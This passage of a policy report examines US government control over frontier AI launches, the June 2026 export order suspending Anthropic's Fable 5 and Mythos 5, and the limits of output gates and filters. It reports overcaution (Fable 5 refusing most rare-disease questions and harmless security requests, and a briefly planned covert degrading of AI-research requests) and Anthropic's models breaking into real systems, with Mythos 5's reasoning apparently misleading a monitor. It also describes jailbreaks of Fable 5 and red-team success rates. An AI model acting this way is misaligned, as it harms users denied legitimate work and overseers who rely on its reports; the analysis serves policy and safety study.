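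The government began to influence the list before the framework existed. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June.

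Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 partners had access to the model at first and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described the government's role more mildly, saying that the company was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

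The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. When a source described this as a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

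A week later, CNBC reported that the White House was taking over the selection of early users. One of its sources said that future programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval for each partner. According to another account in the same report, Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, would have this role. The White House repeated its denial.

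The denial is accurate about the order, which gives nobody the power to approve a launch. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's public statement that it had wanted a broader launch for GPT-5.6 and had limited it at the government's request. But the more sweeping claim that the White House now controls every list rests on anonymous sources. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI still gave the model first to organisations in a Daybreak programme and promised wider access within days. Nothing public shows whether officials approved that list.

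### Whether "voluntary" means voluntary

Critics on the left and the right call this licensing under another name. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as an involuntary approval system in practice.

Their main evidence is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days after Trump signed an order promising no licensing. OpenAI received its own request within two weeks. A company in that position has good reason to agree to whatever officials ask. Levi and colleagues also expect companies that stay out to have a harder time winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. These pressures aren't a legal duty, but a developer planning a launch may treat them much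 like one.

The voluntary form does matter in court. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without a statute, and that judges would quickly block an attempt. This limits what the White House can do to a company that refuses and sues. But a company that agrees to a request has no binding order to challenge, so the public may never learn whether the request was lawful. No public case yet shows what happens when a developer declines a review, and such a case would do more to settle the dispute than the order's wording.

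Keeping the framework secret draws broader opposition. In September, 28 groups signed a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking Trump to release it. The signers included the Center for American Progress, the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. They accept that some parts may have to stay confidential, but want the standards, structure and procedures made public. They warn that rules known only to the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and strengthen those companies' position.

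The evidence for this last point is mixed. Large companies know more about the rules and may be able to advertise their models as government-approved, which worries the smaller developers in Nolan's report. But the review delays the leaders' products and does not affect companies with weaker or open models. Secrecy probably favours large firms, but nobody has yet shown that a smaller one has lost business because of it. The harm is easier to see for a developer close to the threshold, which has to guess whether its next model will need review. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration quoted by PYMNTS, called the approval system "almost vibes-based".

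Another fear is political favouritism. The Center for American Progress points out that, with no public criteria, a president could secretly give one party's campaign organisation early access to a model but not the other's. This case is hypothetical, but a published list of trusted partners would make such favouritism much harder. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and it wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review.

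Supporters of state approval start with the danger that models pose. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes models that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks with little human help. Developers largely agree. OpenAI placed Astra in the company's "critical" category for cyber risk and delayed the launch for more safety tests. If a model can attack well-protected systems, giving only cyber defenders access for a few weeks could be very valuable.

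The James Madison Institute argues that the government doesn't need coercive power, because Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let CAISI test models before launch since 2024. Neither the case for state approval nor the case for voluntary testing requires a secret procedure. There is a reasonable case for hiding the exact test questions, since a developer could train its model to do badly on them and score below the threshold. But China's published standard shows that a state can reveal its pass marks and procedure without revealing the questions its officials ask.

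### Large markets and small ones

Washington can influence a launch because the developers are in its jurisdiction. Other states have to offer them something, usually customers.

Suppose that getting a model approved in one more country costs a developer €3 million in tests, translation and legal work. If 2 per cent of the population pays €240 a year and half of that is profit, the developer earns €2.40 a year per inhabitant. The EU, with 450 million people, would bring in about €1.1 billion a year, so the developer will comply. A country of one million people would bring in €2.4 million a year, which doesn't cover the cost of approval in the first year.

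Penalties make the difference larger. For a developer with worldwide revenue of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent is €600 million, about half a year's profit from the European market in this example. If the small country copied the rule, the maximum fine would equal 250 years of profit there. The developer would probably block local users and leave.

Developers have treated markets in roughly this way. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Italy was applying EU law, so regulators in other large countries could have made the same demands. Google launched its chatbot Bard in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU and Canada. Bard reached the EU in July and Canada in February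 2024, though Google was also arguing with Canada about payments for news.

A large market does not always attract AI developers. Meta's Llama 4 licence still excludes companies based in the EU, and the main American chatbots are not offered in China despite its 1.4 billion people. Apple instead arranged to use Alibaba's AI on iPhones sold there. India has as many people as China but less revenue per user, and in 2024 its own startups were among the strongest opponents of the permission rule.

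A smaller state can try to gain early access to models by offering developers something useful. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading developers' models before launch by agreement, and Levi and colleagues regard its role as more institutionalised than the American framework. The developers get skilled testing, and Britain learns about the models early without a licensing law, though it cannot block their release. A country without such experts could rely on a larger state's approval or set conditions in its own contracts. Its tax office, for example, can refuse to buy a model without EU documentation, even if the government could never persuade the developer to seek a national licence.

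## Who can cut off access: the June 2026 suspension and other cases

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, the company announced plans to give more of them access to an earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get the model once they met the company's security requirements. The first 50 or so partners had already used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, including France, Germany, Japan and India, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

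On 9 June Anthropic launched a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

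The suspension did limited practical damage, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. Software that automatically adopts the latest model was more of a problem, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Security teams that used Mythos 5 lost more, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO among the organisations that lost access.

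### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French engineer working in Chicago. It exempted permanent residents, so Anthropic would have needed to know users' immigration status as well as their citizenship.

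Business customers were even harder to sort because they connect their own software to the model, so Anthropic sees the company's account but not the person typing. A foreign contractor might use the model through a sales tool or a coding program without knowing it.

Even a check that stopped 99.9 per cent of foreign users would have let in 100,000 of them if Fable 5 had 100 million. US export law allows fines of more than $300,000 per violation, without proof of intent. Shutting down was probably the only safe way to comply that evening.

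A future order may not have this side effect. When the Commerce Department began to relax the controls, it listed approved organisations, which are easy to identify because a supplier knows whom it bills. A government could just as easily list foreign ministries to cut off, and American customers would hardly notice. The June order hurt a large American company and its American customers, which probably helped to end it quickly, so a more precise order could last longer.

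### The "is informed" letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department usually does this by publishing a rule. It can also "inform" a single company by private letter that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

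Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that letters like Lutnick's don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter warned of this risk but did not explain it, and the second ground does not obviously justify cutting off users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Belgium.

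It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if the technology itself isn't transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

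The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its executable version, yet the regulations don't treat giving the executable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considers the argument that some outputs, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. That argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

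An American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The Act exempts export controls from most of the usual grounds for challenging a government agency in court, so such cases are hard to win. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little reason to decide the case.

If the critics are right, export law can restrict the transfer of closed weights more easily than remote access, because sending a file abroad looks like an ordinary export of technology. So if a foreign government runs a closed American model in a sealed data centre at home, its next upgrade could be easier to block than a service it uses over the internet. Published open weights are the safest, since the regulations generally exempt technology that anyone can obtain. But Anthropic obeyed within hours despite the legal doubts,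 and foreign customers can't keep using a suspended model while lawyers argue.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells it computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

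Rozenshtein summarises the administration's version, as told by its former AI adviser David Sacks. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly used export controls to stop something close to a cyber weapon. Kessler told the House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

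Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and already known. In the company's later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

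If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese model could already do everything described in the Amazon report, so the order did not keep any of those abilities from Chinese military intelligence. The government may have feared that the same method would unlock more dangerous abilities, but it published no evidence of this.

Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. A political motive would worry a foreign tax office more, because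 the office can study a model's safety tests but can't predict disputes between its developer and the Pentagon.

Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, along with protection against political favouritism, in an essay days before the letter arrived. A statute of this kind would make American decisions easier for foreign customers to predict, but those customers would still have no say in them.

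### Restored in stages

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

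OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, at the White House's request, began the same day. It was much less disruptive than Anthropic's shutdown because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's older models kept working.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for these and future models, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing them and provides no hearing or appeal. Foreign customers depend on the agreement, but they and their governments are not parties to it.

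Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Although no licence requirement remained, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when to give foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

Fable 5 also came back with a small change that customers had not asked for. Anthropic had added a filter against the technique in the Amazon report, and this filter also catches more harmless coding requests. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes it to Opus 4.8.

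Since the launch, Anthropic has also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A tax office that followed Palantir's advice and insisted on zero data retention could not use the model.

### Reactions in Europe, India and the Gulf

The European Commission responded on 14 June. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*.

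National politicians went further and called for AI sovereignty. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists among them the French centrist Gabriel Attal, the French nationalist Jordan Bardella and the Dutch populist Geert Wilders, who otherwise agree on little. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* described the suspension as the long-feared "kill switch" becoming real.

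Allies had little success in Washington. Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. At the G7 summit in mid-June, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models. Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. The EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign the declaration and asked for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models, but didn't get it.

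In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) reports Viola's failure but thinks the fears were overblown. In his view, officials reacted hastily to a jailbreak with the only tool they had, and a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would choose a method less harmful to its own companies. He is probably right about the motive, since an order aimed at Europe would not have cut off American customers. But a tax office loses the service whether or not Washington intended to hurt it. Reiners himself wants the United States to guarantee access.

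India is Anthropic's second-largest market. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that proposals after the shutdown included greater use of open-source models and a $5 billion fund for sovereign AI, about four times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, asked for an assurance that access would not be cut off abruptly. The OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) reports that the US promised India continued access. This is better than the refusal Britain got, but Lutnick's letters leave him free to impose new controls, so the promise's value depends on relations between the two governments.

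The order applied to the Gulf states too, and their data centres would not have protected their access. OpenAI can run its models in Abu Dhabi only by sending the weights there, and a letter like the one in June could require a licence for that. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia already need American licences for their chips, and could come to need separate ones for the models that run on those chips. None of the 14 countries the Financial Times named as homes of new Mythos partners is in the Gulf, though the full list was longer.

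### How the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos

The EU had been trying to get Mythos since the spring. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen asking for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. The Commission said it would use its new enforcement powers under the AI Act to get access from August if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

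By early June Anthropic had offered ENISA access, and the two sides were discussing how to make that access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The June order probably interrupted these talks. Some later reports say it cut ENISA off, but the agency does not seem to have had the model yet.

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission has not said whether its enforcement powers led Anthropic to grant access. OpenAI's speed suggests that a developer's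 willingness matters at least as much as those powers.

ENISA has access to Mythos 5 but not to the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. This lets EU officials study the risks themselves, but it does not let European companies or ministries use the model, and Anthropic could presumably withdraw ENISA's access.

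### Microsoft in The Hague, Mumbai and Paris

Three cases from 2025 involve ordinary software and cloud services, but they raise the same questions.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official, and it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. This wording does not make clear who disconnected him. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

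In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about two days later. The case shows that Europe can also cause a cut-off in another country, and that the user's state may have some power to get a service back if the supplier has staff and customers there and does not want to lose in court.

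The third case concerned disclosure. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data, which were stored in France, would never go to the US government without French approval. He said he could not guarantee this, but that it had never happened.

### Four shocks at the tax office

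A tax office has to plan for several kinds of failure, including a cut-off. The table shows what still works under each of three arrangements after a day and after two years. It assumes the office's own staff run the owned machines and a domestic company runs the rented ones. Only the third arrangement has an output gate.

| Shock | Owned compute, home-held model | Foreign open-weight model on rented local machines | Foreign model behind a local gate |
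|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's state orders a cutoff | **Day:** everything. **Two years:** the same model, on about five-sixths of the chips | **Day:** everything. **Two years:** the downloaded model, if the landlord can keep enough chips running | **Day:** the gate works but has nothing to check, so staff work by hand. **Two years:** normal service only with another model |
| A refused chip licence | **Day:** everything. **Two years:** the existing chips, with no room to grow | **Day:** everything. **Two years:** probably less capacity or a higher rent | **Day:** everything. **Two years:** everything, because the supplier's chips are abroad |
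| A silent model change | **Day:** everything, unchanged. **Two years:** the office can still rerun old decisions | **Day:** everything, if the office checks that nobody has replaced the weights. **Two years:** the same | **Day:** letters go out, perhaps with different refusals. **Two years:** letters still go out, but the office probably can't rerun old decisions |
| The local gate fails | **Day:** everything, because there is no gate. **Two years:** the same | **Day:** everything, because there is no gate. **Two years:** the same | **Day:** no automatic letters. **Two years:** everything, once the office's staff have repaired the gate |

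The five-sixths figure uses the worst-case fault rate from Meta's training run, so the real loss would probably be smaller. The model's age is a bigger concern. If open-weight developers also stopped publishing and Mozilla's trend continued, after two years the office's model would be about 28 months behind the best closed models, which would handle tasks about 36 times as long. The office could still use its model for work such as checking an invoice for a van.

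The gate works best when the United States refuses a chip licence, because checking letters takes only a few ordinary processors. It works poorly against unannounced changes to the model, because a letter that wrongly denies a refund can pass every automatic check. The office can look for such changes by sending the model the same hundred old cases every week and comparing the answers.

The first two arrangements can keep running through a gate failure only because no gate checks their letters. If the office adds a gate to either one, a gate failure could interrupt it too. This risk is easier to accept than a foreign cut-off because the people who can fix the fault work for the office.

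If an order like the one in June had applied to every model from the office's only supplier, the office would have had no model for 12 working days. By the earlier estimate, 31 full-time staff can review a million of the model's decisions a year. If deciding a refund by hand takes ten times as long as reviewing the model's decision, the same staff would have had a backlog of about 43,000 refunds when the model came back.

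The supplier's state can withhold the model, and the user's state can stop the model's answers from taking effect, but neither refusal produces a refund decision. If the supplier's state refuses, the user can carry on only if it already has a model, machines and trained staff at home, because 90 minutes is not enough time to get them.

This local capacity doesn't have to match the foreign service. For the government with 100,000 officials, a downloaded model that handles only the most urgent tenth of the work would need about 100 chips, which would cost about €5 million, or €10 a year per official over five years. The tax office could use this reserve for real cases a few days a month so that staff know it works. During a cut-off, the office could first handle the cases of small firms waiting for large refunds.

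## What a release gate can and cannot stop

An output gate can check whether an act has permission and judge whether the content is harmful. The permission check is exact. A mail system that compares a letter for €4,000 with a permission for €4,000 gets the same result every time, and an auditor can repeat the comparison years later. Judging harm requires a prediction, usually from another AI model, that will sometimes be wrong.

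Most of the conditions in a gate's policy contain some of each. For the tax office's refund letter, they divide roughly like this:

| Condition | What the gate can check exactly | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The address matches the company register | Whether the register is up to date |
| Amount | The letter matches the permission | Whether the law entitles the firm to more |
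| Purpose | The label reads "VAT refund" | Whether the letter does what the label says |
| Approval | An official with the right role has signed | Whether the official understood the file |
| Location | Two organisations have signed a statement about the server | Whether the statement is true |
| Harm | The text contains nothing from a list of banned files or phrases | Whether a new text would help somebody do damage |

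In Das's design, the exit point can read the recipient and the amount directly from the letter, but somebody or something has to interpret the text to determine the purpose.

Checking a user's permission can sometimes establish that a request is legitimate when its wording can't. Suppose two people ask a model for code that breaks into a hospital's server. The hospital has hired one of them to test its defences, and the other is a blackmailer. Their requests may be identical, so a filter can't tell them apart by reading them, but a signed authorisation from the hospital would show which one is legitimate. In its guide to the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that whether penetration testing and similar work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. Fable 5 is supposed to block both people until Anthropic has better ways to limit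 such work to users it trusts.

### The "logic fingerprint"

*Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* proposes a "logic fingerprint" that is supposed to let a gate check how a model reached its output as well as the output itself.

A server can record which tools an agent called and in what order, so a tax office could require an agent to open a firm's claim before drafting a decision. But that record doesn't show the reasons for the decision.

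Anthropic's investigation of its own models, which had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, is a good test of the stronger claim. In July 2026 the company reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. It based this explanation on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly wrote that the targets were simulated.

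In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the worst case from different points, editing the evidence to make a simulation seem less likely. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged more possible harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activity, "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5's statements sometimes didn't match its internal state. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the case because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated.

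Anthropic had the weights, the full transcripts and several weeks, and still could not say with confidence why the model acted as it did. A gate in a European tax office would have only a few milliseconds, and neither the weights nor the full transcripts. Engineers might build a fingerprint that flags unusual internal activity, which could be useful, but it would be another prediction with its own rate of misses and false alarms. The gate's cryptography would prove only that nobody had altered the result.

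### Ten million outputs a day

Suppose a country's offices and companies produce 10 million AI outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly holds 0.1 per cent of the rest. Each day it stops 95 harmful outputs, misses 5 and holds about 10,000 harmless ones (9,999,900 × 0.001).

Fewer than one in a hundred of the outputs the gate holds are harmful. If an official spends three minutes on each output, reviewing them all takes 505 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Each person would review 160 outputs per shift and see only one or two harmful ones.

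A stricter filter helps less than one might expect. If catching 99 per cent of the harmful outputs meant holding 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the gate would stop four more harmful outputs and hold 90,000 more harmless ones.

The state could instead apply the same filter only to a few kinds of high-stakes acts, such as large payments and letters that refuse somebody money. In the table, these acts number 2,000 a day and include 60 of the 100 harmful outputs.

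| | All outputs | High-stakes acts only |
|---|---|---|
| Checked per day | 10,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful outputs stopped | 95 | 57 |
| Harmful outputs the filter misses | 5 | 3 |
| Harmful outputs nobody checks | 0 | 40 |
| Harmless outputs held | about 10,000 | about 2 |
| Share of held outputs that are harmful | 0.9% | 97% |

Almost every alarm is now real. The office could even drop the filter and have about 13 officials read all 2,000 acts. The drawback is that 40 harmful outputs never reach the gate.

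Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the kind of harm. A wrong refusal does its damage when the letter goes out, so a gate on letters can stop it in time. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous as soon as somebody reads them, even if no payment or letter follows. A narrow gate therefore works quite well for maintaining a state's authority over its own administration, but it does little to restrain dangerous output, which requires a broad filter that also produces false alarms.

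The example also treats misses as chance events, but an attacker can retry a blocked request. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a request that is blocked in one wording will often be blocked in others too. Measuring how much retrying helps therefore requires tests against a working filter.

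### Attacks on Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Fable 5 has one of the best-documented filters of this kind. Separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers instead.

Before the launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic also reported in the launch announcement that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's single requests for help with cyberattacks, sent with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

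The filter Anthropic added after the June order blocks the jailbreak from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The Commerce Department's CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change, and Anthropic says CAISI found both extraordinarily strong.

An independent test was less reassuring. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, and a panel of three AI judges checked each apparent success. Simple ways of disguising a request almost never worked. The most successful method, in which an attacking model kept refining its requests, achieved 6.1 per cent of the aims against Fable 5 and 11.5 per cent against Opus 4.8.

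These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The classifiers cover only a few subjects, so for much of the ten-category test, refusals depended on Fable 5's training. The AI judges may also have counted some useless answers as successes. Still, 6.1 per cent after repeated attempts is far below the roughly 50 per cent that 14 independent attempts would give, but far too high for a gate whose failure could kill many people.

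### What the safeguards blocked by mistake

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure is an average over all users and includes both justified and unjustified blocks, but one security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took it for a false-positive rate. The same practitioner complained that routine defensive terms often triggered the filter, including "CVE", the standard label for a publicly known software flaw.

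The average doesn't show the large differences between subjects. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 and three other models eight sets of medical and biological questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. The other three refused at most 0.4 per cent of the text questions.

| Question set | Share Fable 5 refused |
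|---|---|
| Specialist questions with clinical images | 8.0% |
| Specialist board exams | 12.4% |
| US medical licensing exam | 17.4% |
| Questions on published abstracts | 20.0% |
| Tissue images | 41.5% |
| Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% |

Fable 5 got 96.6 per cent of the licensing exam questions it answered right. Most of its misses were questions that all three other models answered correctly, so difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. The rare-disease cases included three patients with Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. In one part of the test, Fable 5 answered two of these cases and refused the third. A permission check would not treat similar cases differently unless somebody had written the rule that way.

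According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected this trouble but deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked, because the alternative was to delay it for everyone by weeks or months. An update on 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests, so the July figures are probably out of date. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic has also started to rely more on permission for professionals, through a programme that verifies life scientists and gives them looser safeguards.

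The filter for hacking became stricter after the June order. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, but the company reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

### A weaker answer, or none

Sending a blocked request to a weaker model helps users more than refusing it, but less than letting the stronger model answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on one set of difficult agent tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8 per cent of those it handled itself, while the completion rate was 17.6 per cent where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole difference.

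Customers who connect their own software to the model may get no answer. Okonkwo and colleagues logged 1,945 refusals through Anthropic's programming interface and found no sign that another model had taken over in any of them. A tax office's agent, for example, would need instructions for handling an empty reply. A vaccine laboratory's VAT claim, full of invoices for reagents, might well have triggered the filter at launch, and without such instructions the agent could have left the claim unprocessed and told nobody.

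One safeguard was also invisible at first. Fable 5's technical documentation said that Anthropic would make the model less effective, without notice, for requests aimed at developing frontier AI models. Researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it reversed the policy within about a day, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change on his blog but added that he would rather see this category of refusals disappear.

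The developer's filter comes before a foreign government's own gate, and the government doesn't control it. The government can add restrictions at its gate but can't remove any of the developer's.

### Why judging content needs more data

To check permissions, the gate only has to record which ones it has used, and it can delete the letters. A filter for harm works better if it keeps the content, because an attacker can split a dangerous project into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its 30-day retention rule. The company says that it logs every time staff look at the data and that it doesn't use the data for training.

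OpenAI and Anthropic have since looked for ways to detect such misuse without holding customers' data themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been testing a system that checks for misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic's system lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, and the review is fully automated. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system reaches them.

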